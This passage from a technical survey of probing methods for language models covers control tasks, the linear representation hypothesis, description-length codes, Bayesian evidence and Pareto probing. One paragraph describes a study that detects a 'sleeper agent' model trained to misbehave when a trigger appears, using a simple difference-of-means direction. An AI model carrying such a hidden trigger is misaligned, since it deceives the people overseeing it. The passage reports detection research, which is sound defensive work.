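The parallel with gain holds for ranking probes on one representation, but the two criteria have different purposes despite their similar formulas. Pimentel and colleagues want KL_c to be small, because a poor control probe makes the gain look larger than it is. Hewitt and Liang want KL_T′ to be large, because a large value means the probe family memorises badly.

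Zhu and Rudzicz also tested how closely selectivity and gain agree. They trained perceptrons on multilingual BERT's vectors to label parts of speech in English, French and Spanish, using over 10,000 combinations of settings. They then ranked the combinations by selectivity in accuracy and by gain in cross-entropy. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish.

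They describe this as high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between selectivity measured in accuracy and in cross-entropy, which was between 0.06 and 0.13. A more natural reading is that none of these rankings agree well. Switching from accuracy to cross-entropy changes the order of the probes almost completely, and also switching from selectivity to gain does not reduce the agreement further. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the theoretical claim. It did show that the smallest probes were not always best. Without weight decay, probes with a single hidden layer of about 40 to 80 units beat both larger perceptrons and probes without a hidden layer, by either criterion.

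### Whether a linear probe is a principled choice

Many researchers use a linear probe to avoid tuning the probe's capacity. This choice would have a justification beyond convention if language models represent concepts linearly. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space. The length of a vector's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the vector changes the model's behaviour accordingly. A strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and a weak version only some.

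The architecture gives the hypothesis some support. Apart from normalisation, the first operation in a transformer's attention heads and MLP layers is to multiply the vector by a matrix. If a linear probe can extract a property, the next layer could therefore extract it in a single step.

Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes and of steering models along single directions as evidence for the weak version. They also describe a 2024 experiment that looked for signs of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. MacDiarmid and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for a few prompts in which it answered "yes" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, did the same for "no", and used the difference between the two averages as their detector. The prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the detector reached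 an AUROC above 0.99, meaning that it scored a random triggered input higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. Such a detector has almost no capacity to memorise, so the separation must already have been in the vectors.

But models also encode some properties in ways that no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues list algorithmic representations that depend on nonlinear transformations and features spread across several interacting subspaces, and they consider the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a law. A linear probe can miss such a property completely, as in the earlier example where the label depended on whether two coordinates were equal.

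Li and colleagues found that a perceptron probe may recover information from GPT-2 that a linear probe misses. In classifying phrases by grammatical type, the perceptron scored 82.1% and the linear probe 71.3%. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the perceptron's advantage was only 2.6 points, so most of the gap on the trained model probably doesn't come from extra memorising. However, the two probes aren't directly comparable, because the perceptron could combine all the layers while the linear probe used only the last one.

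A linear probe can also have high capacity. On ELMo, one got 71.2% of random labels right. With two labels and vectors of d coordinates, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 examples, unless the vectors happen to be affinely dependent. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the limit is 4,097 examples. Many studies have only a few hundred, so a linear probe without regularisation could fit their training labels perfectly even if the labels were random. Testing on new examples exposes this only if they don't share words or templates with the old ones.

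The weights of a successful linear probe also do not necessarily show the direction of a concept, because the probe may use some coordinates only to cancel noise in others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights of its probes with a vector almost identical to the difference between the averages of the two classes. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

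A linear probe is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a property is linearly readable, but it still needs a check for memorisation.

### Control tasks for chains of thought

Recent studies of language models have kept control tasks but changed what the random labels are attached to. For many newer questions, such as whether a model's reasoning is going well, there is no reason to expect a probe to memorise individual words, but it may memorise something else that appears in both the training and test data.

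*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* studies Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers let each model reason step by step through a question and saved a vector at every token. They then inserted each vector into a second run of the same model, in which it had to answer at once. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model now gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. Linear probes predicted this label for questions they had not been trained on, with an average AUROC across 25 tasks of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance.

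Vectors from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by detecting a vector's position in the chain, without using any information about the state of the reasoning. The study therefore used two controls. The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, for example "failed" for every vector at the tenth token and "recovering" for every vector at the eleventh. A probe can predict these labels only by detecting position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. This preserves each position's success rate, but the probe can no longer learn which vectors at that position succeed.

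The average results at the layers the study focused on were:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that linear probes can recognise positions to some extent. The within-position control shows that the real success rates of positions raise AUROC only a few hundredths above chance. Selectivity against this control, the probe's score minus the control's, was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. It was smallest, at 0.042, for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe itself was barely better than chance.

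Probes trained on one task also did better than chance on most other tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.663 for Llama. The within-position control probes averaged 0.518 in the same test, so information about the success rates at each position hardly transfers to other tasks.

These controls rule out position as the main explanation, but the probe could still be recognising easy questions, which may have more vectors that recover the answer. Such a probe would do well on the real labels but fail on the within-position control, which breaks the link between a question and its labels. Shuffling the labels among the positions of each question would test for this, because it preserves each question's success rate.

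## Description length: counting the cost of the probe

Control tasks indicate how much a probe could have memorised, but researchers still have to choose the probe's size by hand. Voita and Titov proposed a score that penalises the probe's complexity directly. They treat the labels as a message and count the bits needed to send it to someone who already has the representations. The message is short if the rule linking representations to labels is simple or can be learned from a few examples.

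The idea comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald and Roos (2019) state it in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* as the claim that the shortest description of a data set provides the best explanation of it.

### Alice, Bob and the labels

Suppose Alice has n representations r and their labels t, while Bob has only the representations. If they have agreed on a probe q in advance, Alice can send him all the labels in

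L = −Σ log₂ q(tᵢ | rᵢ)

bits, give or take one bit for the whole message. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. The sum is the probe's cross-entropy multiplied by the number of labels, so training a probe amounts to shortening the message. Nobody actually sends anything, since only the length matters.

Without a probe, Alice could give all K possible labels the same probability and send the n labels in n log₂ K bits. Voita and Titov call this the uniform code, and they report how many times shorter their own codes are.

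But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe. If she could use it free of charge, she could train a huge probe until it had memorised every label, and the message would shrink to almost nothing. She therefore has to send the probe as well. The most obvious way is to send its weights first and the labels second, which gives a two-part code:

L = (bits for the weights) − Σ log₂ q(tᵢ | rᵢ).

Sending the probe's weights directly is too wasteful for neural networks. A perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which takes ELMo's 1,024 coordinates as input and predicts one of 45 parts of speech, has about 2.07 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take 33 million bits, while the 950,028 training labels of the Penn Treebank take only 5.2 million bits without compression. Voita and Titov therefore use two codes that need fewer bits.

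### The variational code

Most of a probe's weights do not need 16 bits, because small changes to them hardly affect the predictions. The variational code takes advantage of this by replacing each weight with a probability distribution. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, a distribution over weights that they choose before seeing any labels. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for the others. The codelength is

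L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + average over θ drawn from β of [−Σ log₂ q_θ(tᵢ | rᵢ)],

where θ stands for all the weights. The KL term is the price of the probe and the second term is the price of the labels.

The KL divergence appears because Alice gets some of her bits back. She uses spare bits from another message to draw the weights at random from β. Sending those weights with a code based on the prior takes −log₂ α(θ) bits. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat the training, work out β and recover the −log₂ β(θ) spare bits. The average difference between the two amounts is KL(β ‖ α).

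Suppose the prior for a single weight is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If β is a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, encoding the weight takes 6.6 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.1 it takes 3.3 bits, and with 0.5 only 1.2. If β is the same as the prior, the weight needs no bits, and Alice has in effect left it out.

Training minimises L_var as a whole, so it makes a weight more precise only if that saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight. Voita and Titov used a version whose prior favours probes with few units. Training removes units that save fewer bits than they add, and the number that remain is a second indication of how complex the rule is.

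### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending weights altogether. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and the training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on it, and Alice uses that probe to encode the second block. They train again on both blocks, encode the third, and continue until Bob has everything. With blocks that end at labels n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_S = n, the codelength is

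L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σ_j log₂ q_j(labels n_j + 1 to n_{j+1} | their representations),

where j runs from 1 to S − 1 and q_j is the probe trained on the first n_j labels. Each label is new to the probe that encodes it, so memorising earlier labels helps only if it makes later ones more predictable.

For example, take 100 labels with two possible values and blocks that end at 10, 20, 40 and 100. The first ten labels cost 10 bits for any probe. Suppose that the remaining blocks cost the following amounts with probe A, trained on one representation, and probe B, trained on another:

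| Labels | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 41–100 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| All | | 25 | | 42 |

The probes end up equally good, so comparing their final accuracy would probably show no difference. But A learned the rule from 20 examples and B needed 40, and the extra 17 bits measure that delay.

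The online code also distinguishes the two representations of "love" that mutual information could not. With random numbers, each new label takes at least one bit on average, no matter how many Alice has already sent, so a million labels take at least a million bits. If the numbers are near 0 for subjects and near 1 for objects, Alice needs almost no bits per label after a few examples.

The variational code has a separate term for the bits that describe the probe. For the online code, Voita and Titov calculate this number by taking the total codelength and subtracting the bits that the labels would take with the probe trained on all the data. If this final probe needs 0.1 bits per label in the example above, the labels take 10 bits, which leaves 15 bits for probe A and 32 for probe B.

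It is debatable whether this remainder measures the probe's complexity. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the online codelength depends on the learning algorithm but includes no penalty for complexity, since Alice never sends the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also observes that every bit of the code encodes a label, but proves that the remainder is an upper bound on a description length of the trained network's parameters. This description length is relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce, so a large network can have a short description if training usually leads to one like it. The remainder is therefore a defensible measure of complexity, though it does not count the bits in the weights.

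### ELMo's layers with real and random labels

Voita and Titov first tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which each word has a fixed random label. They used the perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which Hewitt and Liang had found to be unselective. Layer 0 of ELMo is a vector for the word alone, and layers 1 and 2 take the context into account. Each cell gives the result for parts of speech first and for the control task second:

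| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

(To judge from the compression ratios in the paper, a kbit here is 1,024 bits.)

On layer 1, the variational code needs about 0.09 bits per real label and 0.51 per control label. The accuracies, 97.5% and 91.9%, are much closer together.

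On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the random labels take over 100 kbits more to describe. Both the accuracies and the description lengths are correct, although Voita and Titov conclude that only description length is correct here. The word alone determines its random label but leaves some parts of speech ambiguous, so a probe that sees only the word has a lower maximum accuracy on the real task. Accuracy doesn't measure the complexity of the probe's rule, which is much greater for the random labels.

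The pruned probes show the difference in complexity. They started with 1,024 input coordinates and two layers of 1,000 units. After training with the variational code, the following numbers remained:

| Layer | Parts of speech | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406-33-49 | 427-214-137 |
| 1 | 664-55-35 | 824-272-260 |
| 2 | 750-75-41 | 815-308-481 |

On layer 1, the probe for parts of speech kept roughly 40,000 of its 2.07 million weights, and the probe for random labels kept about 307,000. Training determines a suitable probe size here, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to try smaller probes by hand to find that the usual ones were too large.

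Both codes rank layer 1 ahead of layer 2 for parts of speech, while Hewitt and Liang's selectivity ranked layer 2 ahead. These results do not contradict each other, because only selectivity subtracts performance on the control task. If we subtract the codelengths in the same way, layer 2 is ahead again, with a difference of 509 kbits in the variational code, compared with 385 for layer 1. Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes do well on layer 1 partly because they can identify words from it. A short code for the real labels does not rule this out, since a rule that relies on word identity can also have a short code.

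### Trained and random networks

If description length measures ease of extraction, it should distinguish a trained network from a random one even when both keep all the information in the sentence. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept the word vectors but had random matrices in place of all the weights above layer 0. This experiment used a different version of ELMo, a different probe and a different corpus, with about two million part-of-speech labels, so its codelengths are not comparable with the earlier ones.

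The results for layer 1, with layer 0 as a reference, were:

| Task | Accuracy (%), trained / random | Online code (kbits), trained / random | Online code (kbits), layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependency label | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 175 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 | 40 |
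| Semantic role | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 60 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 15.9 |

Random ELMo has a longer codelength than trained ELMo on every task. For parts of speech, both random layers have a codelength of 294 kbits, whereas the trained layers differ. Voita and Titov explain that the training objective determines how representations change from layer to layer, and a random network has no training objective.

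They present these results as evidence that codelength reveals differences that accuracy hides. For parts of speech, the accuracies differ by only 2.1 points, while the random model's code is 53% longer. But the accuracy gap looks small mainly because both accuracies are near 100%. The error rates are 2.2% and 4.3%, so the random model makes almost twice as many errors.

For parts of speech, trained ELMo reduces description length by 270 kbits relative to the word vectors, and random ELMo reduces it by 168 kbits, or 62% as much. For dependency labels, random ELMo achieves 68% of the trained model's reduction. A random network mixes each word with its neighbours, and the probe can evidently use this mixture easily enough for these two tasks. For phrase types and semantic roles, random ELMo achieves only about a tenth of trained ELMo's reduction, and for coreference it does worse than the word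 vectors. Training therefore contributed much more to some kinds of structure than to others.

Voita and Titov say that the random model gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This is true on layer 1 if we compare the online code's compression ratios, but the figures for parts of speech show that it isn't if we compare the savings in bits. A ratio exaggerates differences between codes that are already short.

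The pruned probe is nearly the same size for trained and random ELMo. For parts of speech on layer 1, pruning left 878-42-172 units with trained ELMo and 876-50-228 with random ELMo. The random network requires a slightly larger probe, but this difference is much smaller than the one between real and random labels.

In the published version of their paper, Voita and Titov link their score to ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues had left undefined. They relate the description length of the labels to mutual information and equate the description length of the probe with ease of extraction. But the labels' length doesn't depend only on mutual information, because a probe trained on finite data makes errors that a better one would avoid, and those errors add to it. The total length is therefore more meaningful than either part.

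### Ten settings and five seeds

Description length would not be much better than accuracy as a score if it depended heavily on the probe's size. Voita and Titov repeated the control-task experiment in ten settings, using probes with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. On layer 0, the control task had higher accuracy than the real task in eight of the ten settings, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten.

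The codelengths themselves were less stable than this suggests. On layer 1, the online code for parts of speech stayed between 87 and 96 kbits, but the code for the control task ranged from 477 to 790, with the highest values for the smallest probes. A probe with 50 hidden units can't store thousands of word labels, so Alice has to send more bits to correct it. The ranking is stable, and so is the codelength of a task with a simple rule, but the codelength of a task that requires memorising depends on how much the probe can memorise.

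Across five random seeds, the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 varied. Layer 1 had higher accuracy with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%), and layer 2 had higher accuracy with another (97.48% to 97.38%). Layer 1 ranked first under both codes with every seed.

The two codes also agreed with each other, which surprised Voita and Titov. In 2018 Blier and Ollivier had reported that variational codes compress image labels much worse than online codes do. Voita and Titov suggest that the particular variational method may explain the difference. Their evidence covers one model, and all ten settings use perceptrons with the same optimiser. They did not vary the prior, the training procedure or the division into blocks.

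### What Alice and Bob agree on in advance

Critics can most easily object to those three choices, because Alice and Bob settle them before the message begins and the description length doesn't include them. Grünwald and Roos explain that this is a general feature of MDL. A Bayesian code needs a prior, a prequential code needs an estimation method, and other codes need a comparable function that the user has to supply.

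The choice of prior can greatly change the code length. In the earlier example, a weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 took 3.3 bits to encode. It would take 5.9 bits if the prior's standard deviation were 10 instead of 1. For 40,000 such weights, this would add about 100 kbits, more than the whole variational code for parts of speech on layer 1. Training would adjust the weights to the new prior and remove some of the increase, and a wider prior would also lengthen the code for the control task. But the example shows that the number of bits means little without the prior. A prior that favours low-rank matrices, such as one based on the nuclear norm, would penalise a different kind of complexity.

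A prior of fixed width also makes the score depend on the scale of the vectors. If we multiply all the vectors by ten, a linear probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, but those weights may take a different number of bits to encode. Two layers whose vectors differ only in scale could then receive different scores.

For the online code, the training procedure takes the place of the prior. If the optimiser is poor at finding a rule, the rule looks complex. Training procedures also differ between studies. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) trains a separate probe on each successively larger portion of the data, as Voita and Titov did. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series model, keeps updating a single probe and mixes some older examples into each new batch. This saves memory,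 but the resulting codelength is for a different learner.

The code length also depends on how the data is divided into blocks, even when the representation stays the same. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and each further block roughly doubled the total sent until it reached 100%. If Alice and Bob in the example with 100 labels had used only two blocks, ending at labels 10 and 100, they would have encoded the last 90 labels with the probe trained on the first ten. Probe A would have needed 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55 bits instead of 25, and probe B 10 + 90 × 1.0 = 100 bits instead of 42. More blocks give a shorter code in this case, but each one requires another round of training.

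The best reply to these objections is that researchers usually want to compare representations, and a comparison under identical conditions can be sound even if the absolute number is arbitrary. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this by applying an online code to artificial data whose true description length was known. The researchers taught a language model 128 associations between items and labels, varying only the number of bits in the rule that generated the labels (4, 64, 128, 256 or 512). The estimates were between 1.1 and 3.5 times the true length, but their order was correct. To get this result, the researchers had to let later blocks fall back on the original model whenever that gave a shorter code. The test is only indirect evidence about probes on frozen vectors, because it concerned fine-tuning, which changes the model itself.

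### Rankings that change with the amount of data

The result of a fair comparison still depends on how many labels Alice sends. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a curve that plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. The usual evaluation, with a fixed training set, gives one point on the curve. Mutual information depends on the curve's limit for infinite data, while the Bayesian mutual information of Pimentel and Cotterell tracks the curve at each number of training examples. The online code measures the area under the curve from zero to n, the number of labels Alice sends. If the curves of two representations cross, which one has the smaller area can depend on n.

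Their example uses a label that is 1 if a secret subset of the d input bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. They compare two representations: the label itself, flipped at random with probability α, and the original string of d bits. A probe can use the noisy label immediately, but its error rate stays at α however much data it sees. The original bits are useless at first, but with enough examples a probe that solves linear equations can work out the secret subset exactly.

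If α is 0.1 and d is 100, Alice needs about 0.47 bits to send each label given the noisy version, even when the probe knows the error rate. Given the original bits, she needs at most 100 bits in total, because each label either adds a new equation, which takes one bit to send, or follows from the earlier ones. The noisy version therefore gives a shorter code for 100 labels (47 bits against about 100) but a longer one for 1,000 labels (469 bits against 100). The code lengths are equal at about 213 labels.

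Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that do not depend on the size of the dataset. Both require the researcher to choose a loss ε that counts as solving the task. The *ε sample complexity* is the number of training examples that a probe needs to reach this loss. The *surplus description length* adds up only the loss above ε while the probe is learning:

surplus = Σ max(L(i) − ε, 0),

where L(i) is the expected loss after i examples. In an idealised version, the conditional entropy of the label takes the place of ε, so that the surplus counts only the bits that a perfect probe would have saved. But nobody knows this entropy in practice.

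With ε = 0.1 bits, the surplus in the example with 100 labels is 9 + 4 + 2 = 15 bits for probe A and 9 + 9 + 14 = 32 bits for probe B. If Alice sent another 1,000 labels at 0.1 bits each, the total codelengths would rise to 125 and 142 bits. B's codelength would then be 14% longer than A's instead of 68% longer, but the surpluses would still be 15 and 32 bits. Voita and Titov's subtraction gave the same values for the two probes because ε equals the final probe's loss.

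With the new measures, the researcher must choose how much error to tolerate, and that choice can change which representation ranks higher. In the secret-selection example, a researcher who is satisfied with 0.5 bits per label will prefer the noisy version, and one who requires 0.1 will prefer the original bits. Whitney and colleagues accept this and argue that a stated tolerance is better than a tacit choice determined by the size of the dataset. Their measures can also show that no representation solves the task yet with the available data, whereas a codelength always produces a ranking, even when all the probes are still close to guessing.

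Linguists often have a fixed amount of annotated text and may want to know which representation helps most with that much data. The objection applies mainly to comparisons between datasets. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength to compare languages with datasets of different sizes, but this ratio still depends on size. Probe A's ratio rises from 100/25 = 4 after 100 labels to 1,100/125 = 8.8 after 1,100, although the probe learned nothing in between.

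### Averaging over all probes

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, start from a different question and arrive at a closely related score. They argue that researchers should ask how much a representation helps a probe to learn a task, rather than how much linguistic structure it contains. They treat the representation and the probe as one model and calculate its Bayesian evidence, the probability that it would give to the observed labels before any training:

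p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ.

Here P specifies the type of probe and a prior over its weights θ. The integral averages over all possible weights, not just the best ones.

The evidence penalises complexity without a separate term for it. Suppose there are ten binary labels, and a probe family consists of four rules with equal prior probability. If one rule predicts all ten labels and the others each make a mistake, the evidence is 1/4. A family of all 1,024 possible rules for the ten examples also includes a perfect one, but its evidence is only 1/1,024. Taking −log₂ gives codelengths of 2 bits for the smaller family and 10 bits for the larger one. The uniform code also takes 10 bits, so the larger family saves nothing despite fitting the labels equally well.

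Description length and evidence measure nearly the same quantity. The variational code is never shorter than −log₂ of the evidence for the same prior, and has that length only if β is the exact distribution of the weights given the labels. The evidence is also the product of the probability of the first label, the probability of the second given the first, and so on. So −log₂ of the evidence is the length of an online code that sends one label per block and uses Bayesian updating instead of ordinary training. Immer and colleagues note the close connection to Voita and Titov's work in a footnote.

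In practice, they choose the type of probe and strength of weight decay that give the highest evidence for each representation, instead of keeping the probe fixed. BERT may get a nonlinear probe while random vectors get a linear one. They consider this the fairest comparison because each representation gets the probe that suits it best. If Alice had to tell Bob which of the eight types of probe she had chosen, that would add only three bits to her message.

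Across 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. The best probe varied with the task and the representation. A linear probe was enough for random vectors, while BERT sometimes benefited from a nonlinear one. Immer and colleagues infer that a study with one fixed probe may be misleading. They also found that even linear probes can overfit.

fastText had higher evidence than BERT on some tasks that concern the grammatical form of words. Unlike the negative gains that Pimentel and colleagues obtained, this result is not paradoxical, because the evidence depends on how easily a probe can learn the label.

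Random word vectors still identify the word, as in the 2020 experiments, so Immer and colleagues go too far when they write that random representations, by construction, encode no linguistic property. The vectors' low evidence shows only that a probe has difficulty learning from them. The score also depends on the researcher's prior and choice of probes.

### Description length on newer models

Researchers still use the online code, usually because they distrust raw accuracy. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it on the grounds that ordinary probing results depend heavily on the probe's settings. It reports the online codelength divided by the uniform codelength, the inverse of Voita and Titov's ratio, so a lower number means gender is easier to extract.

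*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) applies the code to explanations of a model's behaviour instead of to its hidden vectors. The researchers gave five models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, questions and a text that contradicted what the model had learned in training. For example, one text places the headquarters of the football club Newport County in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" has used the text, while one that answers "Newport" has relied on memory.

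Several methods give each word in the input a score meant to reflect how much it influenced such an answer. Sun and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the five highest scores in the text whether the model had used the text or its memory. They report the online codelength per question, which is low if the scores make the model's choice easy to predict. They also estimated the mutual information between the scores and the choice, but warn that this estimate does not control for complexity and tends to overfit.

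The two measures ranked the methods similarly. When the text contradicted the model's memory, the mutual-information estimate was highest for a method that removes one word at a time. Its scores typically eliminated about 20% of the uncertainty about the model's choice, compared with about 9% for scores based on gradients or attention.

Their own method, MechLight, eliminated about 16.5%. It takes its scores from the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the alternative, so it selects the head by one criterion when the model used the text and by another when it used its memory. A probe might therefore recognise which kind of head produced the scores without learning which words mattered. The online code would not distinguish this shortcut from a genuine explanation, because it measures the complexity of a rule regardless of why the rule works.

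## Accuracy against complexity: Pareto probing

Description length adds the bits needed to encode a probe's errors to the bits needed to encode its rule, so the same total can come from a simple, inaccurate probe or a complex, accurate one. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues keep the two quantities separate by training many probes of different complexity on each representation and plotting accuracy against complexity.

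### Why neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough

Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the equality theorem, and they accept that always choosing the most accurate probe reveals nothing about the representation. Choosing probes this way is much the same as just trying to build the best part-of-speech tagger.

Choosing the simplest probe fails for a different reason. The simplest possible probe ignores its input and always predicts the most common label. A slightly more complex probe can use little more than the identity of the word, which a one-hot vector encodes directly. Researchers who accepted only very simple probes would therefore have to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT does, which Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical. Hewitt and Manning found in 2019 that BERT beat ELMo at every rank of the probe's matrix, but they did not test one-hot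 vectors.

### Frontier and hypervolume

A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes for a representation form its frontier. Take four invented probes, with complexity scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 60% |
| B | 0.3 | 80% |
| C | 0.5 | 75% |
| D | 0.7 | 90% |

C is more complex than B and less accurate, so there is no reason to use it. A, B and D form the frontier.

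The Pareto hypervolume summarises a frontier in one number, which is an area when there are only two quantities. For each limit on complexity, take the accuracy of the best probe within that limit. Below 0.1 there is no probe, which counts as zero. The best probe is A from 0.1 to 0.3, B from 0.3 to 0.7 and D from 0.7 to 1, so the area is

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.71.

This is the average accuracy of the best permitted probe if all limits between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

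The measure comes from optimisation, where it is used to rank sets of solutions to problems with several goals. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines it as the size of the region that the solutions dominate, up to a chosen reference point. In the example, that point is a complexity of 1 and an accuracy of 0. If one frontier is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, it has the larger hypervolume. But a frontier with a larger hypervolume isn't necessarily better everywhere, because two frontiers can cross.

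When the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the reference point. Suppose a second representation has a single probe, with a complexity of 0.05 and an accuracy of 76%. Its area is 0.95 × 0.76 = 0.722, slightly more than the first representation's 0.71. If we count only accuracy above the 50% that guessing would achieve, the second representation's area becomes 0.95 × 0.26 = 0.247 and the first's becomes 0.26, so the order reverses.

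### Rank and nuclear norm

For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues measure complexity by the probe's matrix W. A matrix stretches space by different factors along perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero, and the nuclear norm, ‖W‖\*, is their sum. To get probes with different norms, the researchers minimised

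−Σ log q(tᵢ | rᵢ) + λ‖W‖\*

for many values of λ. A larger λ makes the norm smaller at some cost in accuracy. To limit the rank, they wrote W as a product of two narrower matrices.

The nuclear norm stands in for the rank because it is convex and so easier to minimise, but a matrix with lower rank can have a higher nuclear norm. For example, a matrix with singular values 10 and 0 has rank 1 and nuclear norm 10, while one with singular values 3 and 4 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 7.

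The nuclear norm also depends on the coordinates of the model's vectors. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, if two models always produce identical output scores, their final-layer vectors differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). They argue that a probe family should treat such vectors alike, since otherwise a property may look accessible in one model and inaccessible in an equivalent one. Rank meets this requirement because, if an invertible linear map A changes every vector r into Ar, the matrix WA⁻¹ makes the same predictions as W did and has the same rank. But its nuclear norm is generally different. For example, doubling every vector halves the norm a probe needs to make the same predictions.

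*Pareto Probing* also relates the nuclear norm to description length, but the derivation contains a mistake. Pimentel and colleagues propose the prior

p(W) ∝ exp(−λ/2 · ‖W‖\*²)

and equate it with a Gaussian prior over matrices. The Gaussian prior they give depends on the sum of the squared singular values, whereas this formula squares their sum. For singular values 3 and 4, the sum of squares is 9 + 16 = 25 and the square of the sum is 49. The two agree only if at most one singular value is not zero.

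The difference matters because such a Gaussian prior does not favour low rank. It gives the same density to a matrix with singular values 3 and 4 as to one with 5 and 0, although the second has lower rank and a smaller nuclear norm. The experiments are unaffected, since they used the nuclear norm as the penalty. That penalty can still be linked to description length, because it corresponds exactly to a prior proportional to exp(−λ‖W‖\*).

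### Complexity as the ability to memorise

To compare a linear probe with a perceptron, Pimentel and colleagues measure how well each can memorise, because rank and nuclear norm describe only a single matrix. They shuffle the labels among all the words of the training text, train the probe on the result and measure its accuracy on the same text. The more shuffled labels a probe fits, the more complex it is. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, every occurrence of a word has the same random label, and the probe is tested on new text.

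A stricter version also shuffles the words before the language model processes them, so the probe can't use the regularities of real sentences to memorise. For part-of-speech and arc labelling, this changed BERT's hypervolumes by at most 0.02. On English dependency parsing, probes memorised much less when the text was shuffled too.

Both versions depend on the representation as well as the probe. If shuffling gives two occurrences of the same word different labels, no probe on fastText can fit both, but a large enough probe on BERT can. The same perceptron will therefore usually count as simpler on fastText than on BERT, which favours fastText in the comparison.

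### Families and learned probes, capacity and bias

Pimentel and colleagues point out that some measures of complexity apply to a whole family of probes and others to one trained probe. A measure may also concern capacity or bias, where bias means the rules that training tends to choose.

Limiting the rank to ten reduces a probe family's capacity. A nuclear-norm penalty leaves capacity unchanged because it still allows every matrix, but it biases training towards matrices with a small nuclear norm. Accuracy on shuffled labels estimates a family's capacity under particular training settings. Among learning theory's measures of capacity, Rademacher complexity uses real inputs, whereas the VC dimension uses whichever inputs are easiest to fit with arbitrary labels.

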